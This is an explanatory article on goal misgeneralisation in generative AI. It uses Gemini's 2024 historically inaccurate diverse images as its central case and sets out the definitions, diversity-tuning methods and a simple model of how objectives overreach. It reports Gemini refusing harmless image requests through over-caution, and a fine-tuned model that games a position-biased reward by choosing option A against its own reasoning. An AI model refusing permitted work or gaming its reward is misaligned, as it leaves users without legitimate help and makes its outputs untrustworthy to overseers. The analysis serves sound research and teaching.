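# Goal misgeneralisation in fine-tuned generative models: objectives applied out of context

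## What goal misgeneralisation means for a generative model

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a trained AI model keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for an aim other than the one its developers intended, although both aims fitted its training. Researchers first described it in agents that play simple video games. It may also explain some odd behaviour in generative models, which produce text or pictures on request. Suppose developers train an image generator to show men and women of many ethnicities when a user asks for "a doctor". Another user asks for soldiers of a particular historical army and gets a similarly mixed group. The generator still draws faces and uniforms as well as before, but it has applied the aim of showing varied people to a request where that aim does not belong. The best-known suspected case is the set of historical pictures that Google's Gemini produced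 in early 2024.

### How developers shape a generator

Developers first pre-train a neural network on billions or trillions of examples, such as texts or pictures. This produces what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls a base model, which contains broad information but has no specialised use. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on examples or rewards chosen to change its behaviour. In supervised fine-tuning, they supply examples of the output they want. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely and the penalised ones less likely.

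People cannot score millions of outputs by hand, so developers often train a reward model, a separate model whose scores then steer the fine-tuning. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, set out the usual recipe. A judge compares outputs in pairs and marks the better one. The reward model gives each output a score $R$, and in the simplest case the predicted probability that output $a$ beats output $b$ is

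$$\frac{e^{R(a)}}{e^{R(a)} + e^{R(b)}}$$

Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the judge's choices as closely as possible.

The generator then trains against the scores. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, write the quantity to maximise as

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\ y \sim \pi}\left[\tfrac{1}{c}\, r(x,y) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\right]$$

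Here $x$ is a prompt from a prompt set $D$, $y$ is the model $\pi$'s output for it, and $r$ is the reward. The second term measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, usually the model before this stage, and the constant $c$ sets the balance between reward and drift. The drift penalty discourages the model from gaming the reward or losing its fluency. The average covers only prompts in $D$, so the objective doesn't directly score the model's answer to a request unlike any of them. That answer depends on what carries over from the prompts in $D$.

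Image generators go through much the same process. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) describes the early methods. One of them, ReFL, trained a reward model called ImageReward on human preferences and fine-tuned the generator on its scores. Diffusion models make a picture by gradually removing noise, and another method, DDPO, treated this removal as a chain of decisions and adjusted the model towards chains that earned a high reward. Current systems combine several rewards. *SenseNova-U1* (2026) uses supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning with rewards for legible text, style and general visual quality. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) applies preference rewards to two strong image models, FLUX.2 [dev] and Ideogram 4. The prompt set can be quite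 small. The one for the image generator in *Lens* (2026) held 8,406 prompts, which the developers picked to cover a broad range of uses.

A reward model can also steer results without fine-tuning. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) describes best-of-n sampling, in which the generator makes several candidate pictures and the system returns the one with the highest score. Any objective reflected in the scores then affects which picture the user sees, even though the generator was not trained on those scores.

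### Two definitions

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) gives the definition that carries over best to text and image generators, and frames it for any learning system. The paper starts from the fact that training selects model parameters that score well on the training data. Two settings of the parameters can score equally well there and still behave differently on new data. Which one training produces depends on the inductive biases of the architecture and the training method, and partly on chance.

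In a toy case from the paper's appendix, an assistant learns to book flights from the past choices of a user, Alice. It represents her taste as a weighted sum of three features: cost, number of stops, and whether the flight is at night. Her true weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three features and stops most of all. In both choices the assistant sees, Alice took a non-stop night flight over alternatives that each had a stop. One of the rejected flights was also at night and three units cheaper. Rejecting it implies only that three times the cost weight is at least as large as the stop weight. The true weights satisfy this condition, since −3 is greater than −5, but so do the weights 1, −5 and 2, which also fit every other comparison in the data. An assistant that learns these weights will seek out expensive night flights. Alice's examples contained no mistakes, but she never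 had to choose between two non-stop flights.

Shah and colleagues then need a way to separate what a model can do from what it does. They call a model *capable* of a task in some setting if a little tuning, such as a reworded prompt or a small amount of extra training, gets it to do the task well there. (They describe this definition as provisional.) Its behaviour is *consistent with a goal* if it does the task well with no tuning at all. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when three things hold in the new setting:

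- the model has the capabilities that the intended goal requires;
- its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal;
- its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

In the paper's examples, both goals fitted the model's behaviour during training, and the feedback was correct. If the feedback had favoured the wrong output, the fault would lie in the specification.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021, presented at a conference in 2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues give a narrower definition that covers only reinforcement-learning agents. An agent is trained to maximise a reward $R$, the intended objective, and then placed in a different environment. It misgeneralises if it now earns little reward because it still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward $R'$, its behavioural objective. To make "appears to optimise" precise, they compare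 two explanations of the agent's path, one in which it pursues some reward function and one in which it follows a policy with no aim. To count as misgeneralising, the agent must earn low reward, and the first explanation must give the observed paths a higher probability on average.

Their best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple platform game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent avoided obstacles as well as before, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Shah and colleagues' definition does not require a reward function, which makes it suitable for a chatbot or an image generator. It does require that the model be able to do what its developers wanted.

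### Capable failures and plain incompetence

Many models fail in new conditions because they stop doing anything sensible, which is called capability misgeneralisation. Shah and colleagues produced both this failure and goal misgeneralisation in a single agent. The agent earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it could follow an expert bot that knew the order. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always took a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed the new bot around every obstacle and collected repeated penalties, scoring worse than an agent that did nothing.

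Distinguishing goal misgeneralisation from incompetence matters in practice because greater capability remedies incompetence but may aggravate goal misgeneralisation. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) considers an agent that plans with one learned model of how the world works and another of what earns reward. Improving its model of the world should make the agent less incompetent, but if its model of reward is biased, the same improvement helps it plan more effectively towards the wrong goal.

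In pictures, missing ability is fairly easy to distinguish from goal misgeneralisation. A garbled uniform or a hand with six fingers suggests that the model lacks ability, while a convincing uniform of the right year on people whom the request rules out may be a case of goal misgeneralisation. The tuning test helps here. If a more explicit prompt gets the same model to draw a historically apt group, the model already had the ability. The distinction can be less clear in other cases. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) points out that in real settings a wrong goal may often come with a loss of capability, and it judged the empirical evidence for goal misgeneralisation weak at that date.

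### The needless questions

Shah and colleagues also give an example with Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. They had it evaluate expressions such as x + y − 3 in dialogue with a user. The prompt began with an instruction to ask for the values of any unknown variables and give the answer once it had them all. Ten sample dialogues followed, each with exactly two unknowns.

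The researchers then tried sums with zero, one, two or three unknowns, using 100 randomly generated prompts for each number of unknowns. With one or three, the model generated the right number of questions, though it sometimes got the arithmetic wrong. With none, it still generated a question. Given "Evaluate 6 + 2", it produced "What's 6?" and gave the answer, 8, only after the user had typed 6.

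This fits the definition well. The intended goal was to compute the sum while bothering the user as little as possible, and the model could do sums and ask questions. Its behaviour instead matched the goal of asking at least one question before answering. The two goals required the same behaviour in all ten sample dialogues, since there was always something to ask about. The case is striking because the written instruction already covered the situation, but the model followed the pattern in the examples instead.

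In this example, though, Gopher learned the task from ten dialogues in its prompt, without fine-tuning, so "training" here means learning from examples in context. Present chatbots also behave in a way that is closer to the opposite. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that recent models rarely ask a clarifying question, even when a query is ambiguous. Shah and colleagues caution that they built many of their cases to display the failure, so the cases reveal little about how common it is. The 2022 papers are best read as the origin of a concept, which researchers still use. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats goal misgeneralisation as one of two sources of misalignment, and *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies it in agents from over 100 different training pipelines.

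In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) fine-tuned small and mid-sized open language models by reinforcement learning on multiple-choice maths problems in which the correct answer was always option A. Every reward was correct, but solving the problem and choosing A earned the same reward. On test problems with shuffled answers, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 99% of the time and got 26% right, about what guessing would give. A copy trained on shuffled answers got 67%. In roughly 29% of cases, the biased model worked out the correct figure in its written reasoning and then selected a wrong option, so it could still solve the problem, at least in those cases. The larger Qwen2.5 models kept most of their accuracy under the same training.

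### What the word "goal" claims

Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralisation does not assume that a model has desires or an internal representation of a goal. Saying that a model's goal is to ask at least one question summarises what the model does across a range of inputs and helps predict what it will do on the next one. Ngo and colleagues use a stronger notion, in which a system picks its actions by predicting whether they will lead to outcomes it favours. An image generator could misgeneralise in Shah and colleagues' sense without choosing its actions this way. Some critics still find the word "goal" misleading for such systems.

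A description of a learned goal is a hypothesis, and more than one may fit the model's behaviour. The CoinRun agent might have learned to move right or to reach the tall wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues ran further experiments to distinguish between the two and favoured "move right". Anyone who attributes a learned goal to an image generator should likewise test it against the alternatives.

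### Scope, open-ended prompts and constrained prompts

A model sometimes learns a useful goal but not when to stop pursuing it. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, an agent gains a point for each apple it collects and loses one whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which destroy monsters on contact and so are useful only while monsters remain. The researchers trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present, and tested it on episodes of 200 steps. Once the monsters were gone, the agent often kept collecting shields instead of apples. It had not learned, or had only partly learned, when to stop collecting them, and its behaviour fell somewhere between "always prefer shields" and "prefer shields while there are monsters".

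The scope of an objective is the set of requests it is meant to apply to. For example, a diversity objective is a training target or instruction that makes a generator's outputs show a wider range of people. Its scope includes open-ended prompts like "a doctor", which leave sex and ethnicity unspecified, but not constrained prompts like "a German soldier in 1943", where the historical setting fixes both, with rare exceptions.

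A generator might have learned the goal "show a range of people" or the goal "show a range of people where the request leaves this open". Both goals lead to the same pictures of the doctor but different pictures of the soldier. A developer who inspects ten thousand pictures of doctors, teachers and chefs therefore can't tell which goal the generator learned.

Some requests don't fit neatly into either class. "A nurse in a London hospital in 1955" determines the uniform and the ward, and narrows the range of likely faces but still leaves room for variation. To apply a diversity objective within its scope, a generator has to judge how much each request already determines.

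## How image generators are tuned for diversity, and what went wrong in Gemini

Image generators learn from pictures and captions, mostly from the web, where some groups appear far more often than others. Without correction, a generator tends to exaggerate the imbalance. *Demographic Stereotypes in Text-to-Image Generation* (Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues, 2023) describes training sets that are mostly in English and often contain stereotypes, which the generators amplify. The Washington Post's *Google takes down Gemini AI image generator* (2024) describes an earlier test in which reporters asked Stable Diffusion XL, an open model, for a person receiving social services. Everyone in the resulting images was non-white, and most had dark skin, although US Census Bureau data showed that 63% of food-stamp recipients were White and 27% were Black.

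Robertson, in *Google apologizes for 'missing the mark' after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis*, attributes the exaggeration to generators producing the "best" fit for a prompt. Suppose seven in ten training pictures captioned "lawyer" show men. A generator that favours the most typical lawyer would draw a man nearly every time, rather than seven times in ten as in the training data.

In *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, Shen, Du and colleagues (2023) measured the gender skew in an older model, Stable Diffusion v1.5. They generated 60 pictures for each of 50 occupations and had a classifier label the faces as male or female, which they acknowledge is a simplification. The difference between the two shares averaged 0.67, so the more common sex filled about five pictures in six. The skew doesn't always favour men. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023),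 the people in early users' pictures were mostly white, young and female.

Developers can introduce some of the skew themselves. OpenAI filters sexual pictures out of its training data, which removes a disproportionate number of pictures of women. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened its broad filters and added narrower ones, which reduced this bias. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told The Washington Post that developers should concentrate on curating their data well from the start. But the training sets hold billions of pictures, and it costs much less to correct the system afterwards. The two main ways to do so are adding words to the user's prompt and fine-tuning the generator.

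### Adding words to the prompt

In July 2022 OpenAI changed its image generator, DALL·E 2, so that pictures of people would better reflect the world's population. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* says the technique is applied "at the system level" when a prompt describes a person, such as "firefighter", without specifying race or gender. The announcement doesn't explain the mechanism. Ars Technica's *Google's hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) says the technique works by inserting hidden words such as "Black", "female" or "Asian" into the prompt.

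This rule applies when a prompt describes a person without naming a race or gender, so it covers "a German soldier in 1943" as well as "firefighter". As OpenAI stated it, the rule includes no check for settings that imply race or gender without naming them. The published evaluation couldn't have revealed this gap. Users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds, but that figure would also rise if the technique added variety where it didn't belong.

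Shen and colleagues describe two similar methods from academic research. One adds "male" or "female" at random, but only when the prompt contains an occupation from a known list. The other adds a clause to the prompt, such as "if all individuals can be a lawyer irrespective of their gender". Neither method checks what period or place the prompt asks for.

With DALL·E 3, in October 2023, OpenAI gave the task of diversifying prompts to a language model. In a step called prompt rewriting, GPT-4 expands a user's ChatGPT request into a detailed prompt before the image model receives it. OpenAI calls a prompt "grounded" when it specifies the scene well enough for the image model to follow it closely. The system rewrites only ungrounded prompts, and where a request leaves the make-up of a group open, it adds more varied descriptions of people. This condition is close to the distinction between open-ended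 and constrained prompts, but a language model has to apply it to each request separately.

OpenAI tested whether the rewriting added race and gender to the prompts that called for them, and in what proportions. It also compared six set-ups on a test of its preferred behaviour. The scores are meaningful only relative to one another. Revising the written instructions raised the score from 60.8 to 64.0, and adding a second rewriting step, by a fine-tuned version of the smaller model GPT-3.5, raised it to 77.1. OpenAI launched with the revised instructions alone, which had the second-lowest score of the six, to limit delay and complexity.

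The system card also reports errors of scope. Early versions sometimes added people to a scene or gave human characteristics to things that weren't human. Describing one person could also change how another looked. When a prompt described a guitarist as Asian, the violinist beside him tended to look Asian too, even though the prompt didn't specify her ethnicity, but the word "African" didn't have this effect.

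*DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for generative image AI*, an article in The Decoder, reproduces what it presents as ChatGPT's instructions. One instruction is to diversify "ALL images with people" and include each person's descent and gender. If the text is genuine, this instruction is much broader than the conditional rule in the system card.

The rewriting seems to have depended partly on surface wording. For *Rendering misrepresentation*, Baum and Villasenor (2024) tested DALL·E 3 in March and April 2024 and examined the rewritten prompts. "A group of rich people" became a description that opened with "A diverse group of elegantly dressed people", while "Rich people" became a description of a ballroom party with no mention of diversity. They concluded that "a group of" was a key trigger, although the phrase is irrelevant to whether variety suits the request.

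There are still good reasons to rewrite prompts. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* points out that a chatbot often has no information about who the user is or whom they expect to see. A varied set of pictures makes it more likely that at least one will suit them.

### Training towards a target distribution

Fine-tuning can build the preference into the image generator itself. In the method that Shen and colleagues devised, the developer picks an attribute with $K$ classes, such as male and female, and a target distribution $\mathcal{D}$, such as half of each. Training then repeats these steps:

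1. The generator makes a batch of $N$ pictures, $x^{(1)}$ to $x^{(N)}$, from a single prompt.
2. A separate classifier $h$ estimates the probability of each class for every picture, which gives a vector $p^{(i)}$.
3. The method draws $N$ classes at random from $\mathcal{D}$ and writes each as a vector $u^{(i)}$, with a one for the class and zeros elsewhere. It then finds the pairing $\sigma$ of pictures with classes that requires the least total change:

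$$\sigma^* = \arg\min_{\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left| p^{(i)} - u^{(\sigma_i)} \right|_2$$

4. Averaging over many such draws gives the probability of each class being the right target for a given picture. The likeliest class becomes the picture's target $y^{(i)}$, and its probability becomes the confidence $c^{(i)}$.
5. The loss penalises each picture according to how little probability the classifier gives its target class. It skips pictures whose confidence falls below a threshold $C$:

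$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[c^{(i)} \ge C\right] \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}\left(h(x^{(i)}),\, y^{(i)}\right)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the target class.

A batch might contain four pictures of doctors, which a classifier rates as male with probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. The goal is half men and half women, so four targets are drawn at random, each equally likely to be "male" or "female". The closest match between pictures and targets always assigns "female" to the least male-looking pictures first. The fourth picture therefore gets "female" unless all four draws are male, so its confidence is 15/16. The third gets "female" if at least two draws are female, which has a probability of 11/16. By symmetry, the first and second pictures get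 "male" with confidences of 15/16 and 11/16. If the threshold is 0.8, only the first and fourth pictures count. Training pushes the fourth towards looking female and leaves the first much as it was.

The full loss has two more terms. One keeps each picture close to what the original generator would have made from the same starting noise, and the other keeps the faces realistic. The penalty for changing a picture is larger when the original already matches its target.

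The method worked well by its own measures. When the researchers balanced gender and race together, the average gender gap fell from 0.67 to 0.16, and the average gap between pairs of four broad racial groups fell from 0.42 to 0.09. Appending the clause about "all individuals" to the prompt reduced the gender gap only to 0.55.

The target $\mathcal{D}$ is the same for every training prompt, and a prompt affects the loss only through the images it produces. Any limit on where the objective applies must come from something else, such as the choice of training prompts. In the main experiments, the researchers created these prompts by inserting 1,000 occupations into a single template, "a photo of the face of a [occupation], a person".

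In another experiment, they added an age target for every occupation, with 75% of people under about 39 and 25% older. The average share of older people was 24.8%. The original model had drawn senators only as old, which the researchers count as a bias. But most real senators are well over 39, so a generator that met the target for them would depict them less accurately than the original did.

The effect also spread beyond the template, which Shen and colleagues count as a strength. For "A philosopher reading. Oil painting.", the gender gap fell from 0.80 to 0.23 and the racial gap from 0.45 to 0.31. Pictures of two or three people also became more varied, though the template asked for one face. This did no harm because all these requests are open-ended. But it shows that an objective trained on plain photographs of faces can affect quite different requests, and nothing in the loss specifies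 which ones it should leave unchanged.

Such a change can be very small. In one version, the researchers trained only five "soft tokens", adjustable vectors that the system places before the user's prompt, and the gender gap still fell to 0.24. The system adds the same vectors to every prompt, so they act like a fixed written instruction, except that they are learned.

Relying on a classifier is also risky. When the researchers fine-tuned the part of the generator that draws the picture, it sometimes produced faces that the classifier labelled as one sex and people perceived as the other. They recommend fine-tuning the part that processes the prompt instead. Other researchers adjust the distribution of attributes during generation. *Inference-Time Attribute Distribution Alignment for Unconditional Diffusion* (2026) does this for generators that take no prompt, so there is no need to determine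 which requests call for variety.

### Sets of pictures and single pictures

Diversity of people is a property of a set of pictures, so a single portrait of a doctor can't be diverse. The loss above reflects this. With a batch of one picture and an even target, "male" and "female" each have a probability of one half, so the confidence is 0.5. Any threshold above 0.5 excludes the picture, so training has nothing to correct.

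Prompt rewriting handles one request at a time, but it can still produce variety across a set of pictures if it picks a term at random each time. Adding "diverse" to every request for a group instead requires variety within each picture. In a town where one person in ten belongs to a minority, about 66% of random groups of four residents (0.9 to the fourth power) contain no one from the minority. A generator that matched the town would show such groups in about two-thirds of its pictures. If it made every group mixed instead, the minority would fill at least a quarter of the places rather than a tenth.

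DALL·E 3 added variety within some pictures of groups but not across a set of single portraits, where it was needed. When Baum and Villasenor asked 20 times for "a group of rich people", slightly fewer than half the pictures showed some variety. When they asked 20 times for "a successful person", every picture showed someone who appeared to be white, male and young. None of the 20 rewritten prompts for these portraits mentioned ethnicity, gender or age.

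A constrained prompt also changes how a picture should be judged. A set of pictures of doctors can be skewed, but no single picture is wrong because of the doctor's sex or ethnicity. A picture of a German soldier in 1943, however, can be wrong on its own. If three such pictures show a white man, a Black man and an Asian woman, the set is varied, but at least one picture is historically false, and probably two are.

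Many requests need their own distribution of people. Baum and Villasenor give the example of street scenes in Reykjavik and Tokyo, which are realistic only if they show the mix of people typical of each city. The distribution $\mathcal{D}$ in the loss would therefore have to change with the prompt. For the race and sex of the US Founding Fathers, it would contain only one class.

### Gemini in February 2024

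Google added image generation to its chatbot Bard at the start of February 2024. It renamed the chatbot Gemini on 8 February (SiliconANGLE, *Google apologizes over Gemini image generation inaccuracies*, 2024). Complaints spread about two weeks later. A former Google employee posted images generated from requests such as "a Swedish woman" and "an American woman". According to Robertson, nearly everyone in them appeared to be a person of colour. Other users, many of them right-wing critics of Google, then asked for historical figures.

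One of Robertson's colleagues at The Verge asked Gemini for a German soldier from 1943 and got illustrations of what appeared to be a white man, a Black man and an Asian woman. Robertson asked for a US senator from the 1800s, and the results included what looked like Black and Native American women, although the first woman did not enter the Senate until 1922. The Washington Post describes a viral post in which the prompt "a portrait of a Founding Father of America" produced a Native American man in a headdress, a Black man, an Asian man and another man with darker skin, all in colonial dress. The same account showed an Indian woman and a Black man as popes.

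Some of these pictures are more wrong than others. The Catholic Church bars women from becoming pope, but the Post notes that several cardinals then considered possible successors to Pope Francis were Black men from African countries. "A pope", with no date, could accurately be shown in more ways than "a Founding Father". The same viral post showed a Black woman and a non-white man as Vikings, and there is archaeological evidence of Black people in Viking-era Britain.

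Gemini didn't behave this way every time. On 21 February Robertson asked for "the Founding Fathers" and got group scenes of almost exclusively white men. A Post reporter who asked for an engineer, a teacher, a handsome man and a gay couple also got white people. The Post said it was unclear how widespread the problem was. Users shared screenshots of the errors because they were striking, so the screenshots show that the errors happened but not how often.

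Users also reported that Gemini refused to draw white people. When Robertson tried it on a desktop computer, it refused to show German soldiers or officials from the Nazi period, or "an American president from the 1800s". It refused to draw Vikings for one Verge reporter but drew them for Robertson. Complaints had spread by then, so some of these refusals may have come from a hurried fix.

On 21 February Google said that the wide range of people Gemini depicted was "generally a good thing" but was "missing the mark here". Jack Krawczyk, who led the product, wrote that Google would continue to reflect its global user base "for open ended prompts", such as a person walking a dog. He added that historical contexts "have more nuance to them" and that Google would "further tune" for them. The next day Google paused the generation of pictures of people (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image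 tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*).

Google's fuller explanation came on 23 February from Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, identified two separate faults:

- Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, and this tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range".
- Over time the model became much more cautious than Google intended. It treated harmless prompts as sensitive and refused to answer them.

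The first fault put diverse people into historical scenes. The second was over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. Raghavan also writes that the goal was to recognise that someone who asks for football players may want a range of people, while giving an accurate picture to someone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog" or for people in a particular historical setting. By this account, Google always wanted the objective to have limits, but the post appeared after the failure and doesn't show whether anyone had written those limits down before launch.

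On 27 February Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that some of Gemini's responses were "completely unacceptable". NPR's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* reports that he promised better testing and a relaunch within weeks. Google began to restore pictures of people about six months later, in late August 2024, with a newer model, Imagen 3, starting with paying subscribers.

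### The disputed cause

Raghavan wrote in his post that Google built the feature on the image model Imagen 2 and "tuned" it. The post doesn't specify which part of the system Google tuned or how, or mention prompt rewriting. Google declined to answer The Washington Post's questions. The WSVN news report *Google says its AI image generator would sometimes overcompensate for diversity* called the post a "partial explanation".

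The word "tuned" is ambiguous. NPR took it to mean fine-tuning, but OpenAI's DALL·E 3 document refers to "tuning the system prompt", which means revising written instructions. Google could have meant either or both.

Several outlets concluded that Gemini added diversity terms to users' prompts. Platformer states this as fact without naming a source. Ars Technica infers it from the resemblance to OpenAI's technique and from a user who had apparently persuaded Gemini to describe its own instructions. That description is weak evidence, since chatbots can invent such details. Tom's Guide's *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* also places the fault in the step between the user and Imagen 2, but notes that Google hadn't confirmed the instructions.

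Mitchell described two possible mechanisms to The Washington Post. In one, the system adds a term to the prompt, perhaps at random, so that "portrait of a chef" becomes "portrait of a chef who is Indigenous". In the other, it generates, say, ten pictures, ranks those with darker-skinned people higher, and displays the top four. Neither requires changing the trained image model.

A detail in Robertson's report suggests that Gemini added words to users' prompts. When she asked for a senator from the 1800s, Gemini's written reply included the phrase "diverse US senators". Her request hadn't included the word "diverse", so the language model had apparently introduced the idea. Neither re-ranking the finished pictures nor fine-tuning Imagen 2 alone would explain this. One reply can't establish how the whole system worked, but together with the similar designs at other companies, it makes added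 words the most likely explanation.

One hypothesis for why the system added such words to historical requests is that Google gave the language model a written rule to vary the people in every picture. The rule may have had no exception for historical settings, or it may have had one that the model applied poorly. The model would then have applied the rule to a request for a 1943 soldier just as it did to a request for a chef.

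The other hypothesis is that Google fine-tuned a component which learned to add variety everywhere. Solana gives the most detailed version in *Google's Culture of Fear*, an article for the online publication Pirate Wires. In this account, Gemini passed requests for pictures to a smaller language model used only to rewrite prompts. Google had trained this rewriter with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by adjusting only a small set of added weights. Another language model generated the training examples from several pages of instructions on diversity. The rewriter might turn a request for an auto mechanic into a list of mechanics of different ethnicities and sexes, which then went to the image model.

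If nearly all the examples were open-ended requests like this one, the rewriter could have learned to add variety without learning when not to. But the model that wrote the examples may also have added variety to historical requests, in which case the rewriter learned to do the same. Solana's article doesn't describe the examples in enough detail to distinguish these possibilities. It also relies on unnamed employees and is openly hostile to Google's diversity policies, so its technical claims need independent confirmation.

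A language model can respond differently to the same request on different occasions, so either a fixed instruction or a trained rewriter could have produced white Founding Fathers in one picture and a mixed group in the next. Either could also explain why more explicit prompts failed. Morris reproduces a user's complaint that asking for greater historical accuracy made the pictures less accurate, and Ars Technica includes results for a "historically accurate" medieval British king among the pictures it describes as historically wrong. If another component changes the prompt after the user has written it, a clearer request may never reach the image model intact. In that case, the pictures reveal little about whether Imagen 2 itself could have drawn the right people.

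The distinction affects both how to prevent the failure and whether Gemini counts as a case of goal misgeneralisation. Developers can fix a written rule by adding the missing exception, but a rewriter that learned too broad a rule needs different training examples. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on the AI that US federal agencies may buy. The order cites the case without naming Gemini and attributes it to training that put diversity ahead of accuracy, but gives no technical evidence for that explanation.

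### Similar failures at Adobe and Meta

Other companies' generators made similar mistakes. *Adobe Firefly repeats the same AI blunders as Google Gemini* (Albergotti, March 2024) reported them in Adobe's image generator, citing its response to a request for German soldiers in 1945 as an example. The Decoder's *Firefly follows Google's footsteps in creating AI images that distort historical reality* describes pictures of Black soldiers in Nazi Germany and Black Founding Fathers. Baum and Villasenor note that Meta's generator, Imagine, drew criticism for racially diverse Founding Fathers. Ars Technica had tested Imagine in December 2023 and noticed what looked like the same practice of inserting diversity into prompts.

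Adobe's case suggests that better training images don't solve the problem by themselves. According to Platformer, the company had paid photographers for thousands of new photographs to improve Firefly's training data. Good data may reduce the need for a diversity objective, but a system that has one must still apply it only where it fits. *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a controlled test in which adding diversity instructions made DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion less accurate about who took part in historical events.

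Dave Willner, who had led trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that the problem was solvable but would take a lot of work, and that Google's staff probably hadn't had the resources to do it in time. Adobe responded that Firefly isn't "meant for generating photorealistic depictions of real or historical events". That describes Firefly's intended use, but users can still ask for a soldier of 1945, and Firefly still has to select who appears in the picture.

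## Why training on open-ended prompts leaves an objective's limits unlearned

A developer who wants more varied pictures of people will usually train on requests for doctors, teachers and chefs, because the original model's pictures of them are skewed. The training then includes no requests for which variety would be a mistake. The problem is the same whether the developer fine-tunes the image generator, a language model that rewrites prompts, or a reward model that scores the pictures.

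### Two rules with the same score

Suppose the value of a picture $y$ for a prompt $x$ is

$$V(x,y) = F(x,y) + w(x)\,D(y)$$

$F$ measures how well the picture fits the request, including any historical facts, and $D$ is a bonus for diversity. Since a single picture can't be diverse, $D(y)$ rewards a picture for showing someone from a group the model draws too rarely. The weight $w(x)$ expresses the scope of the objective. It is 1 for "a doctor", 0 for "a German soldier in 1943", and something in between for the London nurse of 1955.

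The model learns its own weight, $\hat w(x)$, from prompts, pictures and scores, without access to $w$. The rule "diversify when the prompt leaves room" corresponds to $\hat w = w$, and the rule "always diversify" corresponds to $\hat w = 1$ for every prompt. If every training prompt has $w(x) = 1$, the two rules score each training picture identically, so the data give no reason to favour either. The same is true of an arbitrary rule such as "diversify unless the prompt mentions a lighthouse", provided that no training prompt mentions one.

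Collecting more open-ended prompts doesn't help, because each new prompt also has a weight of 1. More careful scoring doesn't help either, because the scores are already right. The model is like the flight-booking assistant in Shah and colleagues' toy case, which had no example of Alice choosing between two non-stop flights.

A few constrained prompts favour the intended objective over "always diversify", but only weakly. Suppose ten of 8,000 prompts have a weight of 0. "Always diversify" then goes wrong on one prompt in 800, so learning the exception barely raises the average score. Ordinary testing can easily miss the error too. If one user request in 1,000 is constrained, a random sample of 300 requests contains none about 74% of the time.

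Penalising drift from the original model doesn't teach the fine-tuned model where the objective stops applying, because the penalty, too, usually covers only the training prompts. Shen and colleagues' loss has a similar term, which limits how much fine-tuning changes a picture of a doctor. It doesn't protect a picture of a soldier in 1943 from such changes, because their main training prompts mention no dates.

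### A worked example

Reinforcement learning with a drift penalty, in the form that Clay and colleagues give, has a simple optimum. For each prompt, the quantity to maximise equals a constant minus the model's divergence from one particular distribution. The model therefore does best by matching that distribution:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/c}$$

At the optimum, each picture's probability is its probability under the original model multiplied by $e^{r/c}$, then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to one. As before, $c$ sets the balance between reward and drift.

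If the reward is 1 for a picture of someone outside the majority group and 0 for any other picture, and $c$ is 0.5, the odds of a rewarded picture rise by a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4. If the original generator draws such a person for 20% of requests for "a doctor", the odds go from 0.25 to 1.85 and the share rises to 65%, which is the change the developers wanted.

If 2% of the original generator's pictures for a historical prompt show a person whom the historical facts rule out, the same factor raises this share to 13%. For a system that returns four pictures at once, the chance that at least one is wrong rises from 8% to 43%.

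This is only an illustration, and it assumes that the reward's effect carries over fully to the historical prompt. The table gives the results for that prompt when only part of the bonus carries over.

| Share of the bonus that carries over | Chance that a picture is wrong | Chance of at least one wrong picture in four |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 8% |
| A quarter | 3% | 12% |
| Half | 5% | 19% |
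| All | 13% | 43% |

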